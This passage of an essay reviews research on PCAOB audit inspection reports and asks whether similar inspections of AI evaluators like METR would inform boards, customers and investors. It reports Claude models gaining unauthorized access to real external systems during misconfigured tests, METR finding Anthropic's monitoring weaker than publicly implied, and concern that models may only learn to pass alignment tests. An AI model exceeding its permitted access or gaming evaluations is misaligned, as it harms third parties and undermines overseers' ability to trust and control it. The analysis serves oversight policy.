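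| Communicates well with the committee and managers | Rarely | Always | 0.79 |
| PCAOB inspection results | Worse than average | Better than average | 0.59 |
| Robustness of audit procedures | Below average | Above average | 0.56 |
| Quality control | Below average | Above average | 0.38 |
| Partner's experience in the industry | 2 years | 10 years | 0.31 |

Doxey and colleagues emphasize that committee members gave accuracy the most weight, as predicted. Inspection results came third, and their effect is clearly different from zero (t = 4.4). They carried less weight than accuracy, but the difference between inspection results and communication could be due to chance.

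Accuracy's lead over inspection results depends heavily on the levels the researchers chose. An audit team with four wrong opinions in ten would be extraordinarily bad. In the same study, about 1 to 2 percent of companies later had to make a serious restatement in recent years, so two real firms would rarely differ by more than a point or two. Their inspection results can differ far more: in 2025 the deficiency rates of the six largest firms ranged from 5 to 34 percent. A committee choosing between real firms might therefore see larger differences in their inspection reports than in their accuracy, even if it cares more about accuracy in principle.

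When asked to rank the six attributes directly, the same people placed inspection results relatively low and partner experience relatively high. Surveys may therefore understate how much the results influence committee members who see them. The researchers are cautious about this comparison because they designed the study to test accuracy against the other attributes and had few participants. An attribute can also gain influence just by appearing on a short list on a screen.

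The participants also received simpler information than the PCAOB publishes. They read on a screen that a team's inspection results were better or worse than average, a comparison that actual reports don't include. Abbott and colleagues' participants likewise saw results that were plainly good or bad. The two experiments show that people will use a clear verdict on an auditor, as clients apparently did when peer reviewers gave one. They are weaker evidence that people can work out such a verdict from the reports as published.

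### Good news and sampling methods

An inspection report lists what went wrong in the audits and includes almost nothing about what the auditor did well. Audit firms have long considered this unfair. In *An Examination of the Effects of PCAOB Inspection Selection Method*, Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments to test whether investors would judge auditors differently if the reports also mentioned strengths.

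Participants saw one of three kinds of report. The first followed the PCAOB's traditional practice and listed only deficiencies. The second also listed only deficiencies, but came from a "balanced" system in which inspectors report any strengths they find. The third came from the same system and listed some strengths, though fewer than deficiencies. The experiment included the second kind because the absence of strengths is bad news under a balanced system, whereas readers can't infer anything from it under the traditional practice.

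Disclosing strengths affected investment decisions by changing investors' ratings of the audit and their confidence in the company's financial reporting. This suggests that investors don't fully adjust for how one-sided current reports are, despite the PCAOB's warning.

The experiment shows that reported strengths influence investors, but it doesn't show that they make investors' judgments more accurate, so it isn't enough to justify adding strengths to PCAOB reports. Praise for a firm's training program could reassure a reader about an auditor that had failed to test a company's revenue. Inspectors would also need a consistent rule for what counts as a strength, and firms would have an incentive to lobby for more of them.

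Cohen and colleagues also varied whether the inspectors had picked the audits at random or by risk. Investors took this into account in the experiment on a "macro" investment but ignored it in the one on a "micro" investment. If "macro" means roughly a broad holding and "micro" a single company, investors recognized that a sample of risky audits gives a poor picture of the whole market but didn't apply the same reasoning to one company.

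Ignoring how the PCAOB selects audits for inspection could seriously mislead investors. At EY and KPMG, the deficiency rate among audits picked for risk was almost three times the rate among the others. An investor who applies the higher rate to a company's audit without knowing whether that audit was risky will probably be too pessimistic. The PCAOB already publishes the numbers needed to correct for this at the largest firms, but investors who ignore the selection method have no reason to look for them.

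## Whether reports on AI evaluators would reach and move those who rely on them

AI developers have begun to hire outsiders to check their models and safety practices, much as companies hire auditors to check their accounts. Nobody appears to inspect these outsiders and publish reports on them, so there is no direct evidence on whether boards, customers or investors would use such reports. The PCAOB research suggests which features would matter, but applying it to AI is mostly inference.

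### Evaluators and the missing inspector

An AI evaluator is a body that tests or audits an AI developer's models or safety practices. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which tests the most capable ("frontier") models and reviews developers' own risk assessments. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

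A METR report on Anthropic corresponds to an auditor's opinion on a client's accounts. A PCAOB inspection report would correspond to a report on METR itself, which might cover whether METR had enough evidence for its conclusions or had financial ties to Anthropic. A good evaluator may publish alarming findings about a developer where a careless one might miss the problems and publish reassuring findings.

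In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommended in January that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. No such body seems to exist yet. Some firms, including Schellman, hold accreditation for AI assurance. Accreditation can show customers that a firm met certain requirements, but not how well it carried out a particular assessment.

Outsiders learn about evaluators' mistakes mainly from the evaluators and their clients. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available AI models in March and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both as near misses.

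Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the incidents, which Anthropic found later while gathering transcripts for METR.

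These disclosures are useful, but each organization decided what to investigate and what to disclose. An inspector would also examine work in which nobody had reported a problem.

### What the new rules would publish

In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier AI developers. Starting January 1, 2028, SB 315 requires developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and build very large models to hire an independent third party to audit them every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this.

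According to Cooley (2026), the auditor will judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. It must also send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Wilson Sonsini explains that the auditor will have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published with redactions.

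Thirty days is very fast by the PCAOB's standards. The developer apparently writes the summary and chooses the redactions, which gives it some control over what the public learns. But if state officials receive the full text, they can see what the developer left out.

The law also requires developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, including the thresholds for catastrophic risk. A clean audit may therefore show only that a developer followed a weak framework. Auditors must be competent and free of specified conflicts of interest, but Cooley's summary doesn't mention any inspection of the auditors.

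The milestones announced for the White House accord of September 29, 2026 do not include publishing what auditors find. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House announced in December that each company is to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date.

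Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. Desai has a commercial interest in stricter qualifications, since Schellman sells this type of service, but the gap still matters. The federal government also has a voluntary framework for testing models, but it has not made it public, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

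Brundage and colleagues propose three ways to oversee the auditors. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for public assessments of the quality of audits and auditors. The evaluation field would set up an accreditation program with several tiers. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards. In the paper's summary of recommendations, only the first proposal includes a commitment to publish. Several of the co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits, though they are also proposing an inspector for their own employers.

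### Who could act on a bad report

Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need reliable checks on AI developers. The table also includes developers' boards and the general public. Its last two columns are inferences from what each group has the power to do, because nobody has yet studied how these groups react.

| Reader | After a bad report on a developer | After a bad report on its evaluator |
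|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | Delay a release or order repairs | Order new tests or hire another evaluator |
| Business customer | Limit its use of the model or buy another | Ask the developer for a second assessment |
| Insurer | Raise the premium or exclude AI risks | Give less weight to that evaluator's approval |
| Investor | Sell, or press the board to act | Discount the developer's safety claims |
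| Regulator | Investigate the developer | Require another audit, if the law allows it |
| General public | Avoid the product or complain | Very little |

The board has the most direct power, and Brundage and colleagues would give it the full report, but it may not use its power to ask for outside scrutiny. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could request an external review of the company's risk report but had not done so.

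It also matters who picks the evaluator. At a public company, the audit committee picks the auditor, not the managers whose figures the auditor checks. Illinois requires the developer to hire an auditor. If the managers who want to release a model also choose who audits its safety, they may prefer a lenient firm, and a bad report on that firm might not deter them from hiring it.

Business customers are freer to switch than boards are, because they can often buy a similar model elsewhere. But they can use a report on an evaluator only if they know which evaluator checked their supplier. An auditor signs its opinion on a public company's accounts, so any investor can look up that auditor's inspection reports. Desai argues that executives buying AI systems need to know who did the assessment, which safeguards it covered and what it left out.

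More investors may soon have a reason to read reports on AI evaluators. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has filed registration papers with the SEC to sell shares to the public. Its shareholders could then include people who know its safety record only from public documents.

### Features that would make the reports useful

Share prices moved after PCAOB reports when investors could link a finding to a particular company, so a report on an evaluator would probably have the most effect if it named the developer and the model. It might also need to specify the version. Developers adjust a model and the software around it after release, so a finding about a test in March may not apply to the product customers use in June.

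Delay would do more damage than it does in auditing, where prices already responded less to late reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of July 15. METR reviewed two sections and published one review on October 20 and the other on November 5, about 14 and 16 weeks after that coverage date. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the coverage date was before Anthropic released its Opus 5 model. Any inspection of METR's reviews would come even later. With delays as long as the PCAOB's, readers would often learn about a faulty test only after the developer had replaced the model.

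Clients of audit firms responded to the plain verdicts in peer reviews, and a customer without technical staff would probably also want an overall rating of an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", but these describe how much confidence an audit can support, rather than how well the developer did. Auditors depend more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out serious deception by the company at the highest. The paper places the best current practice at level 1 and considers levels 3 and 4 unachievable for now. Customers could easily misread a level 2 audit as a better result than a level 1 audit, when it only means the auditor looked harder. A tier of accreditation for the evaluator itself would be closer to the verdict that clients used in peer reviews.

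The PCAOB normally withholds its criticism of an audit firm's quality control from the public, but similar criticism of an AI evaluator could be the most useful part of a report. It would cover how the evaluator isolates its tests from the internet, protects its clients' secrets, handles conflicts of interest and decides when it has enough evidence. A weakness in any of these could affect every developer the evaluator works for.

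The case for some initial secrecy is stronger for AI evaluators than for auditors, because publishing an unrepaired security flaw at an evaluator would help anyone who wanted to steal information about AI models. An inspector could allow a short time for repairs and then publish the criticism whether or not the evaluator had fixed the flaw. The evaluator would still have a reason to act quickly, and its clients would still find out what had gone wrong.

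### An evaluator with four clients

Suppose an evaluator called Northgate has four clients, all AI developers. An inspector examines one assessment for each client and finds that Northgate had too little evidence to conclude that one client's model would refuse to help with cyberattacks. Like the PCAOB, the inspector does not name the client.

For a customer of one of the four developers, the chance that the finding concerns its supplier is now 25 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for each client in the earlier example of an audit firm with six faulty audits among 1,000 clients. If the customer would pay 2 percent less for a model with a faulty assessment, a finding that doesn't name the developer justifies paying 0.5 percent less, or $50,000 on a $10 million contract. If an investor would likewise pay 2 percent less for a holding in a company with a faulty audit, the reduction on a $10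 million holding in one of the large audit firm's clients is only $1,200.

Northgate's client would probably not stay anonymous for long. The developers with sound assessments have a reason to tell their customers so. Once two of them have, each of the other two has a 50 percent chance of being the client, and a third announcement identifies it. A technical detail could also identify the client. If only one of the four developers lets customers download its models, any mention of a downloadable model would reveal which developer it is. The inspector could remove such details, but a customer may need them to judge whether the problem affects its own use.

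Secrecy is also harder to give up than in auditing, because a finding about a test of an unreleased model could show the other three developers what that model can do. An inspector might therefore give Northgate and the developer a chance to correct errors, then publish a report that names the developer but withholds some technical evidence.

A deficiency rate based on four assessments would be almost useless. One faulty assessment out of four is 25 percent, but if the four were a random sample of Northgate's work, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6 to 81 percent. Readers would learn much more from being told what Northgate did wrong and whether it used the same method for the other three clients.

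The client with the faulty assessment might want to leave Northgate, but it would have few alternatives. A replacement needs technical skill and enough security to handle the developer's secrets. Anthropic also requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It has named three evaluators it works with and says it is in early discussions with several other organizations. Even those three may not be interchangeable, since SecureBio specializes in biological risks. The developer might keep Northgate but pay for more work in the area the inspector criticized, as large companies seem to do with their auditors. An inspector might hesitate to bar Northgate, because that would leave four developers without an evaluator at once.

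METR has worked for a similar group of clients. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. METR named the four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so readers would know that a flaw in the pilot's common method could weaken the conclusions about all four.

### What METR's readers could not see

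In its August risk report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. Anthropic gave METR the internal version, which contained material it had removed from the public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

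Some examples that Anthropic had withheld led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. The review corrects that impression, but its readers can't see the examples, so they can't tell how much weaker the monitoring was or whether METR interpreted the examples fairly.

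An inspection report on METR could help here. An inspector with access to the examples could check whether they supported METR's conclusion and publish the answer without revealing the examples. For now, readers have to rely on METR's reputation.

METR's information was also limited. Its October review, which Jurkovic and colleagues described as relatively lightweight, relied entirely on the internal risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions when Anthropic checked the text before publication.

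The reviews that METR published in November drew on much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers saw less of the evidence this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The deeper access probably made METR's conclusions more reliable, but it left the public less able to check them.

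Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes one difference between the public and private versions of the risk report. In public, Anthropic described a large speed-up in its research that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with the estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

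METR's readers do have one advantage over readers of PCAOB reports, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers of a PCAOB report get no such hint about a withheld Part II. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February 2026 report, had followed a similar practice. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, and it tried to indicate where nonpublic evidence had influenced its conclusions.

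### Limits of the comparison with auditing

PCAOB inspectors can compare an auditor's work with written standards that the profession has developed over decades, but AI evaluators have no comparable standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

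The Illinois law doesn't solve this problem. It requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Such standards can require an auditor to plan the work, gather enough evidence and stay independent, but they can't specify how much testing would show that a model is safe. An inspector who faulted an evaluator on that point might only be offering a second opinion. An evaluator could also get a perfect inspection report for following the usual tests carefully, even if those tests miss the most dangerous behavior.

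Even without a settled science of AI evaluation, an inspector could check simpler matters, such as whether a test environment described as offline was connected to the internet, or whether an evaluator helped design the safeguards it was assessing. In the early years, inspections limited to such faults would probably be more credible than a grade for the evaluator's judgment of catastrophic risk.

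Because AI develops quickly, audit findings about it can also go out of date sooner than an opinion on a company's accounts. Annual accounts cover a fixed period, so an opinion on them does not lapse when the next year begins. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that audit findings should expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A report on an evaluator might stay relevant somewhat longer than a report on a model, because an evaluator that fails to isolate its tests may well make the same mistake with the next model, whoever develops it.

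The most important difference is who bears the harm. A shareholder who loses money after a bad audit chose to buy the shares and could have spread the risk over many companies. Someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model or heard of its evaluator. The developer's customers might have had no complaints about the model, and might even have preferred it because it had fewer restrictions.

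Market pressure could therefore favor lenient evaluators. Some companies accused of misreporting seem to have left their auditors because the inspection findings were too closely related to their own conduct, and a developer might similarly leave an evaluator because its tests were strict. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for favorable auditors. If the people at risk can't choose the evaluator, a regulator has to act for them. The Illinois attorney general will receive the audit reports, but Cooley's summary of the law mentions no power to disqualify an auditor for poor work.
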